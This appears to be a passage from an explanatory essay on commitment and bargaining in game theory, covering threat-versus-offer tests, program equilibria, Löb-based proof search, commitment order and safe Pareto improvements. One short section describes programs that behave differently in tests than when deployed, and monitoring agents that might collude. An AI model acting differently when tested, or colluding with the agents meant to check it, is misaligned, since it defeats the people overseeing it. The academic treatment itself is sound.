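Kokotajlo is fairly optimistic for another reason. The more agents resist exploitation, the less anyone gains by committing to exploit them, and he expects most agents to have some resistance from their evolution or training. This would favour Yudkowsky's rule, which works best when few people accept anything. But Kokotajlo is guessing which agents will exist, and the rule itself doesn't make his guess true.

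### Telling threats from offers

Yudkowsky also favoured responding to offers but not to threats. A player must then tell them apart, which is hard because a threat can be worded as an offer. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* gives the example of "a charitable gift of not blowing up your car".

In *Coercive Offers*, Stevens discusses a test that Steiner proposed in 1975 for distinguishing offers from threats. It compares how good three situations are for the person who receives a proposal: complying, not complying, and never having received it. A proposal is an offer if complying is better than not complying, and not complying is as good as never having received the proposal. It is a threat if even complying is worse than never having received it. A "throffer" combines the two: complying is better than never having received the proposal, and not complying is worse.

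| Proposal | Complying | Not complying | No proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Baron demands 10 for his silence | −10 | −100 | 0 | threat |
| The Baron demands 10 for his silence and a painting that the Countess values at 30 | 20 | −100 | 0 | throffer |
| A proposer offers $1 out of $10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | offer |

Stevens objects that a proposal can be an offer even if the recipient would do better to decline it. The last row shows another difficulty. Under the test, a demand for $9 is an offer, so a responder who accepted all offers and refused all threats would take the $1. She still needs an idea of fairness and a rule for responding when someone violates it.

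The test also depends on what would have happened without the proposal. In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) argues that in legal disputes about blackmail and contracts, a threat is coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the threatened act would not have happened if nobody could have made a threat. The Baron's threat is contrived because he would otherwise have had no reason to reveal the affair. A bank that sends a letter warning that it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage would want the house or the money anyway, so the owner should not treat the letter as blackmail.

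Whether a demand is a threat or an offer then depends on the speaker's motives. Suppose a man asks a woman for $1,000 to help a child in danger. If he would have helped without payment had he thought he couldn't influence her, he is making a threat. If he doesn't care about the child, he is offering a service. One reader noticed that this gives people a reason to become callous or even sadistic, so that their threats look like offers. To avoid rewarding this, the woman has to ask whether the man cares and, if he doesn't, why not.

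The same problem arises with an opponent that can't respond. A driver should swerve for a boulder that happens to roll onto the road, since refusing to swerve won't make future rockfalls less likely. The longer account of the acceptance rule treats a boulder as a threat if someone put it there to make her swerve. But the driver may be unable to tell the difference, so anyone who wants to force her off the road has a reason to make it look like an accident.

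Another reader suggested calling a demand extortion if the target would be better off known for refusing such demands, and trade if the target would be better off known for accepting them. By this test, the Baron's demand is extortion. So is a proposer's offer of $1, because he would have offered $5 to a responder who he knew would refuse anything less. A commenter on *Duller blackmail definitions* similarly suggested that people call a demand blackmail once they have decided to refuse an unfair division.

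This test fits both blackmail and the ultimatum game, but a player can't use it to choose a policy, because she must know which policy serves her best before she can apply the test.

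## Programs that read each other: commitment without a first mover

A responder in the ultimatum game can't tell which policy serves her best, because that depends on the proposer's policy, which may depend on hers. Suppose both players write their policies as computer programs, submit them at the same time and let each program read the other's code. Neither player commits first, but each program's move can still depend on the other's code.

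In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other player's program and outputs an action. Tennenholtz gave the idea its standard form in *Program equilibrium* (2004). A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one, which makes it a Nash equilibrium between players who choose programs instead of actions.

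### A pair of programs for Chicken

Suppose each driver hands the steering over to a computer, and both submit this program.

**The matching program**

1. Compare the text of the other program with the text of this one.
2. If they are identical, swerve. Otherwise, go straight.

Both cars swerve, and each driver gets 0. If B submits a different program, A's program goes straight, so B gets −1 if his program swerves and −10 if it doesn't. Both are worse than 0, so B has no reason to change his program, and neither does A.

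In ordinary Chicken, either driver would now do better by going straight. Here, a driver can't go straight without changing the text of the program, and the other program reacts to the change. A program that always goes straight is equivalent to throwing out the steering wheel. It gets −10 against A's matching program, because A's program doesn't choose the best response to what it reads.

Howard's metagames also had an equilibrium in which both drivers swerve, but A's policy had to be one level above B's, whereas the two matching programs are on the same level. Game theorists call choices simultaneous if neither player knows the other's choice, and sequential if one player sees the other's choice and can respond. Neither term fits two programs that each try to make their choice depend on the other's, an arrangement that the forum post *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* describes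 as a loop.

### What the folk theorem allows

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how much players can achieve with commitments of this kind. In the paper, a "device" is anything that chooses a player's act based on the other player's device, such as a program, a lawyer with instructions or a shop's newspaper advertisement. For any two-player game with finitely many acts, the paper constructs a set of devices whose equilibria include every pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce the pair by some joint choice, possibly a random one, and each player must get at least what they could secure if the other did everything possible to hurt them.

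In Chicken, the worst B can do to A is go straight, in which case she can swerve and get −1. The theorem therefore covers every possible pair of average payoffs in which both drivers get at least −1.

| Average payoffs (A, B) | What happens | Devices that support it |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | both swerve | two matching programs |
| 1, −1 | A goes straight and B swerves | A's program always goes straight, B's always swerves |
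| −1, 1 | B goes straight and A swerves | the same programs exchanged |
| −1, −1 | they crash one time in ten and otherwise both swerve | programs that share a lottery |

The bully's outcome in the second row needs no clever programming, because A can't improve on 1 and B would crash if his program went straight. More generally, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if nobody chooses at random in an equilibrium of the original game, that equilibrium is also a program equilibrium.

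So removing the order of moves doesn't decide who gives way. It makes the even split possible, but the bully's outcome is still an equilibrium, and so is the wasteful one in the last row, where both drivers do as badly on average as a follower. The drivers also have to expect the same equilibrium. If A submits the matching program, hoping for an even split, and B submits a program that always goes straight, hoping A's will swerve, they crash, although each program belongs to some equilibrium.

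Some outcomes require a lottery that neither player can rig. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, each player can fight or relinquish. Both get 2 if both fight, and both get 0 if both relinquish. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. No single pair of acts gives both players more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who fights would give them an average of 5 each. To do this, each player can toss a coin in private and label their program 0 or 1 accordingly. If the labels match, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. If they differ, the second fights and the first relinquishes. If a player submits a program with no label, the other player's program fights, so the player without a label gets 2 at most. As long as one player chooses their label by a fair toss, the other can't change the odds.

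Kalai and colleagues also let players decline to use a device and play the original game directly, where the other side's device cannot read their choice. A driver who declined would face a program that goes straight and get at most −1.

Conditional commitments can contradict each other. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Similarly, if A's rule in Chicken is to copy B and B's rule is to do the opposite of A, no pair of choices fits both rules. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment device respond to the other device, rather than to the action the other device selects. An advertisement is then acceptable only if it sets a definite price in response to each advertisement the competitor might place. A promise to match the competitor's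 posted price is acceptable because the posted price is part of the competitor's advertisement.

### Recognising cooperation by proof

The matching program is brittle. If another driver writes the same program with one variable renamed, the texts differ and the cars crash. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) make the same criticism of matching programs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two slightly different versions defect against each other.

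A more robust program would respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. But two programs that run each other may never finish, as happened to the boss's program and the mayor's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) therefore assumes that every program eventually stops, or that failing to stop counts as some default act, such as betrayal. The default matters a lot in Chicken. If it were to go straight, a program could commit to going straight by never stopping, just as a driver can by throwing out the steering wheel.

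*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies programs that look for proofs about each other. Its main example is DUPOC(k), short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. It goes through every possible text of up to k characters, looking for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Since a sound proof system proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

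Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the two programs would do, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and both would betray.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, explains this. It states that if a proof system can prove "if C has a proof, then C is true" for a statement C, it can also prove C. Here, C is the statement that both programs cooperate.

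1. If C has a short enough proof, both programs find it.
2. A program that finds it cooperates, so C is true.
3. The proof system can establish steps 1 and 2 from the programs' code, so it can prove that if C has a proof, then C is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove C.
5. The programs find this proof and cooperate.

The fourth step turns a conditional statement into an unconditional one. The proof of Löb's theorem does this with a sentence that refers to itself, roughly "if this sentence has a proof, the programs cooperate". The programs don't have to follow an endless chain of reasoning about each other, because the self-reference fits into a finite proof. Critch and colleagues use a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, since a real program has to stop searching for a proof at some point.

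They also study CUPOD(k), which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will betray it. With a limit of ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always betrays, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion, it finds a proof and betrays. Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough k betray each other, even though CUPOD seems friendlier than DUPOC and never betrays a program that cooperates with it. The argument is the same as before, with betrayal in place of cooperation.

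Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. They couldn't prove it, because the proof system might not treat the words "cooperate" and "defect" the same way, even though the two programs look like mirror images. Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system in which swapping the two words turns every proof into another proof of the same length. Swapping them also turns DUPOC into CUPOD, so the two programs must do opposite things. DUPOC can't be the one that cooperates, since it would then be cooperating with a program that defects against it. DUPOC therefore exploits CUPOD, rather than reaching the compromise that the reader who swapped the labels in the mayor's story guessed such symmetry might produce.

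The same method works in Chicken. Suppose a program swerves if it finds a proof that the other program will swerve, and otherwise goes straight. By Löb's theorem, two copies with a high enough proof-search limit both swerve. If B instead submits a program that goes straight against A's, A's program can't find a proof that B's will swerve, so they crash. If B's program swerves, he gets 0 or −1. He can't get more than 0 either way, so the pair of copies is an equilibrium. A's program is also less brittle than the matching program, because it will swerve against a differently written program if it can prove that the other one will swerve.

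But A's program still crashes into a program that always goes straight. Proof search helps two drivers recognise each other if both want the even split, but if a driver wants to win and expects his opponent's program to swerve, it gives him no reason to accept the even split.

Searching every text in order for a proof takes far too long, since the number of texts grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues point out that programs can try likely proofs first. Two copies of DUPOC finish almost immediately if they start with the proof of mutual cooperation. Cooper and colleagues think a bigger problem is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of some programs, such as a large neural network.

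### Simulation with a chance of stopping

A program can run another program without analyzing its code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that runs its opponent's program without looping forever.

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program against this one, and do whatever it does.

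When two of these programs meet, each simulated program may simulate the other, but the chain has a chance ε of stopping at every level. If ε is 5%, the chain is 19 simulations long on average. The program at the innermost level cooperates, the one above copies it, and so on outwards, so both real programs cooperate every time. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

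In Chicken, the corresponding program swerves 5% of the time regardless of the other program and otherwise copies it. A driver who always goes straight against it gets −9.45 on average. But the program doesn't quite sustain an even split, in which both drivers swerve. A driver gains 1 by going straight when the program swerves and loses 1 by swerving when the program goes straight, but the program copies only 95% of the time. A driver whose program goes straight at random about one time in 380 would therefore come out ahead, though by less than 0.0001.

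A harsher punishment would remove this gain. Cooper and colleagues designed simulating programs that can take into account everything that happened at earlier levels, as a player in a repeated game can remember all previous rounds. Their design also works with more than two players. If three of Oesterheld's programs each simulated both of the others with probability 95%, every simulation would start 1.9 new ones on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues' programs avoid this by reading a shared sequence of random numbers that determines in advance how many levels there will be.

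With such a sequence, these programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than they could secure on their own. The bully's outcome in Chicken fails this condition because the driver who swerves gets exactly −1, the amount they could secure alone. Cooper and colleagues also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't support every outcome that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

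None of these programs simply predicts the other's move and chooses the best response. A program that did so would swerve for one that always goes straight. For the same reason, the simulated player can act as a leader in the games that Kovařík and colleagues study. Reading the opponent's program helps a driver only if her own program sometimes departs from her best response and the opponent knows this.

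### Seeing only part of a program

So far, each program could read the other in full. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that get only partial information, such as how the other program behaved in a test or which company made it. If both players can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they like, the only equilibrium outcomes without random choices are those of the original game.

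In Chicken, this would eliminate the even split, leaving only the outcomes where one driver wins and the other swerves. Suppose the drivers can test each other's programs in a driving simulator, but a program can detect whether it is running in the simulator or on the road. B can submit a program that swerves in every test and goes straight on the road. A's program can't punish him because it can observe only his program's behavior in the tests.

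Duclaux and colleagues then ran computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, varying how much the programs could learn about each other. More transparency led to more cooperation, both in the equilibria and in simulated populations where successful programs became more common. They haven't proved that this always happens, since a program that receives different information may also behave differently. They are concerned with artificial agents that are supposed to check each other's work. Cooperation between such agents would be collusion, so a designer might want them to know less about each other.

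### Submitting the programs in turn

All of these results depend on the players submitting their programs at the same time. If A publishes her program while B is still writing his, she can choose one that always goes straight, and B's best response is to submit one that swerves.

This remains true if commitments can refer to each other. Landis and Schwartzbach study "absolute commitments", which are irrevocable and can depend on the other players' commitments. Players make them one after another. In their story about the letters to British submarines, the enemy committed first, and the prime minister had to respond. They also imagine a prime minister who commits first, announcing that Britain will order no retaliation if its enemies do the same, and will otherwise attack them pre-emptively. The enemies now do best to comply. In both versions, one side's commitment depends on the other's,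 and the side that commits first gets its way.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game resilient if absolute commitments, made in any order, leave its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. They solve the game by backward induction, so each player takes the earlier commitments as fixed and chooses the best response. The ultimatum game is not resilient, because a responder who commits first can take the $9 that would otherwise go to the proposer.

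A game is resilient if backward induction already gives every player their favourite outcome, because nobody then has a reason to threaten anyone. Other cases are harder to judge. The escrow scheme for digital products is not resilient, because the seller can force the buyer into a false dispute by threatening to submit the wrong file unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The seller earns the same whether or not the buyer disputes, so the attack depends on assuming that a seller with nothing to gain will still choose what is worse for the buyer.

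Landis and Schwartzbach compare this with a second escrow scheme, in which disputes go to an arbiter who usually, but not always, identifies the honest side. A seller who forced the buyer into a false dispute might lose it, so the seller no longer gains from the threat. They prove that this scheme is resilient. Their method for checking resilience is fast for any two-player game where players take turns and see every move. With three or more players, they show that the problem is computationally hard in general, so a designer may have no practical way to check a complicated contract.

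A third player can sometimes protect the victim of a threat, but only by committing early enough. In one of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, the first player threatens to hand the final choice to the third player, who would then choose the outcome that the second player likes least. The third player can defeat this threat by committing beforehand to choose something milder if the first player makes the threat. If the third player commits last, the others know that he will choose what he likes best, and the second player gives in. Landis and Schwartzbach prove more generally that giving another player the last commitment never prevents an attack that already worked. The Countess's brother, the Archduke, must therefore bind himself before the Baron does.

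### Withdrawing late commitments

Two drivers who commit at nearly the same time can still crash, because one may commit before hearing that the other already has. The Boomerang protocol's compulsory delay is meant for this case, and two rules are supposed to prevent new races during the delay.

1. Before the delay ends, the player submits a final decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, in encrypted form, and reveals it afterwards. Anyone who learns the decision early can cancel the commitment.
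2. A player's decision may depend on another player's only if the other's delay ends first.

If B pulled his lever after A, only B may make his decision depend on A's, so both know which of them should give way. The encryption is there to stop B from showing A that he has already decided to go straight. If B could show this, the drivers would start a new race to be the first to show a final decision.

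Another rule lets an earlier player make her decision depend on a later promise, so the drivers can improve on a hasty result. In the protocol's example, the driver who swerves ruins his paintwork and gets −20, while the other gets 10. He offers to stop, declare her the winner and pay her 1 if she stops too. She then gets 11 and he gets −1.

One commenter objected that the second driver was always free not to commit, and that a first driver who might lose her advantage would use an irrevocable commitment instead. A defender of the protocol replied that the second driver may have committed before he heard the news, and that the first driver loses nothing because her decision becomes final before his. This is a good answer for honest mistakes, but it helps less against a driver who wants a reputation for never backing down, since he can still keep his commitment. A driver could also get around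 the secrecy rule by announcing his decision and having a trusted agent encrypt and submit it. Since the protocol protects the first driver's advantage, both drivers still want to be first.

### Revealing information on conditions

Negotiations can also fail because one side knows something that the other doesn't. Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing $10, and the responder has an offer of $6 from somebody else. The proposer doesn't know this and offers her $3. She refuses and takes the $6, and he gets nothing, although both would have preferred $7 for her and $3 for him. She could show him the other offer in writing, but he might then persuade whoever made it to withdraw it, and offer her $1.

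In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton study commitments that deal with this problem by letting a player reveal private information on condition that the other side has made a suitable commitment. In the example, the responder's program would read the proposer's program and show the letter only if that program will offer $7 and leave the rival alone. Players who can reveal information freely often do so without such a condition, but DiGiovanni and Clifton give examples in which conditional disclosure makes an efficient outcome possible and free disclosure doesn't.

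This matters because private information is a serious obstacle to bargaining. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a classic theorem about a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. Under the theorem's assumptions, no procedure can guarantee that the two make every worthwhile trade if each acts in their own interest and no outsider subsidises them.

The method works only if the responder can prove her offer is genuine and both programs are readable and binding. Zhu and colleagues object that players may be unwilling or unable to reveal their strategies or source code, and that their conditional commitments may be incompatible. Conditional disclosure also doesn't determine how the players divide the money. The proposer's program might offer $6.50 in return for seeing the letter, while the responder's accepts no less than $7.

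### Replacing a conflict with a cheaper one

If players can't rule out a clash, they might still be able to make it less harmful, but the obvious way can backfire. Suppose two drivers let computers play Chicken for them, then fit their cars with soft bumpers, so that a crash gives each of them −2 instead of −10. Going straight is now less dangerous, so in the equilibrium where both computers choose at random, each goes straight half the time and a quarter of games end in a crash. Each driver gets −0.5 on average, compared with −0.1 without the bumpers.

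The drivers can avoid this if both also tell their computers to choose as if a crash still meant a loss of 10. The computers then play exactly as before, and only the damage from a crash changes.

| | Each computer goes straight | Crashes | Each driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bumpers | 10% | 1% | −0.10 |
| Bumpers, computers take them into account | 50% | 25% | −0.50 |
| Bumpers, computers ignore them | 10% | 1% | −0.02 |

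Game theorists call the last arrangement a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. This one is safe because the drivers don't need to know how their computers will play. If the computers always crash, each driver gets −2 instead of −10, and if they never crash, nothing changes. Neither driver gives up bargaining power, since each computer plays as aggressively as before.

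The same approach could work for blackmail. Suppose the Baron and the Countess agree that if she refuses to pay, he will tell only her brother, so that each of them would lose 5 instead of 100. If the Baron takes his smaller loss into account, she has to refuse two times in three to deter him, instead of one time in 11. So the agreement is safe for her only if he is no more likely to threaten her than before. He would accept it only if she fears the new threat as much as she feared the scandal.

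Each side therefore has a reason to cheat. If A's computer secretly takes the bumpers into account while B's ignores them, A's always goes straight, and she gets 0.7 on average while he gets −1.1. Programs that read each other could prevent this by using the bumpers only if both ignore them when choosing, and otherwise playing the original game. But this works only if the programs really can read each other, and a driver who can swap in a program that looks the same can still cheat.

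The drivers must also agree on what should replace the crash. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each of them 0 on average. They could also let A win, which would give A 1 and B −1, or let B win, which would do the reverse. All three are better for both drivers than the crash, which gives each of them −10. But if each driver insists on winning, they are playing Chicken again, and if neither gives way, they get the original crash. They are then no worse off than if they had never looked for a replacement, unless the hope of finding one made their computers more willing to go straight.
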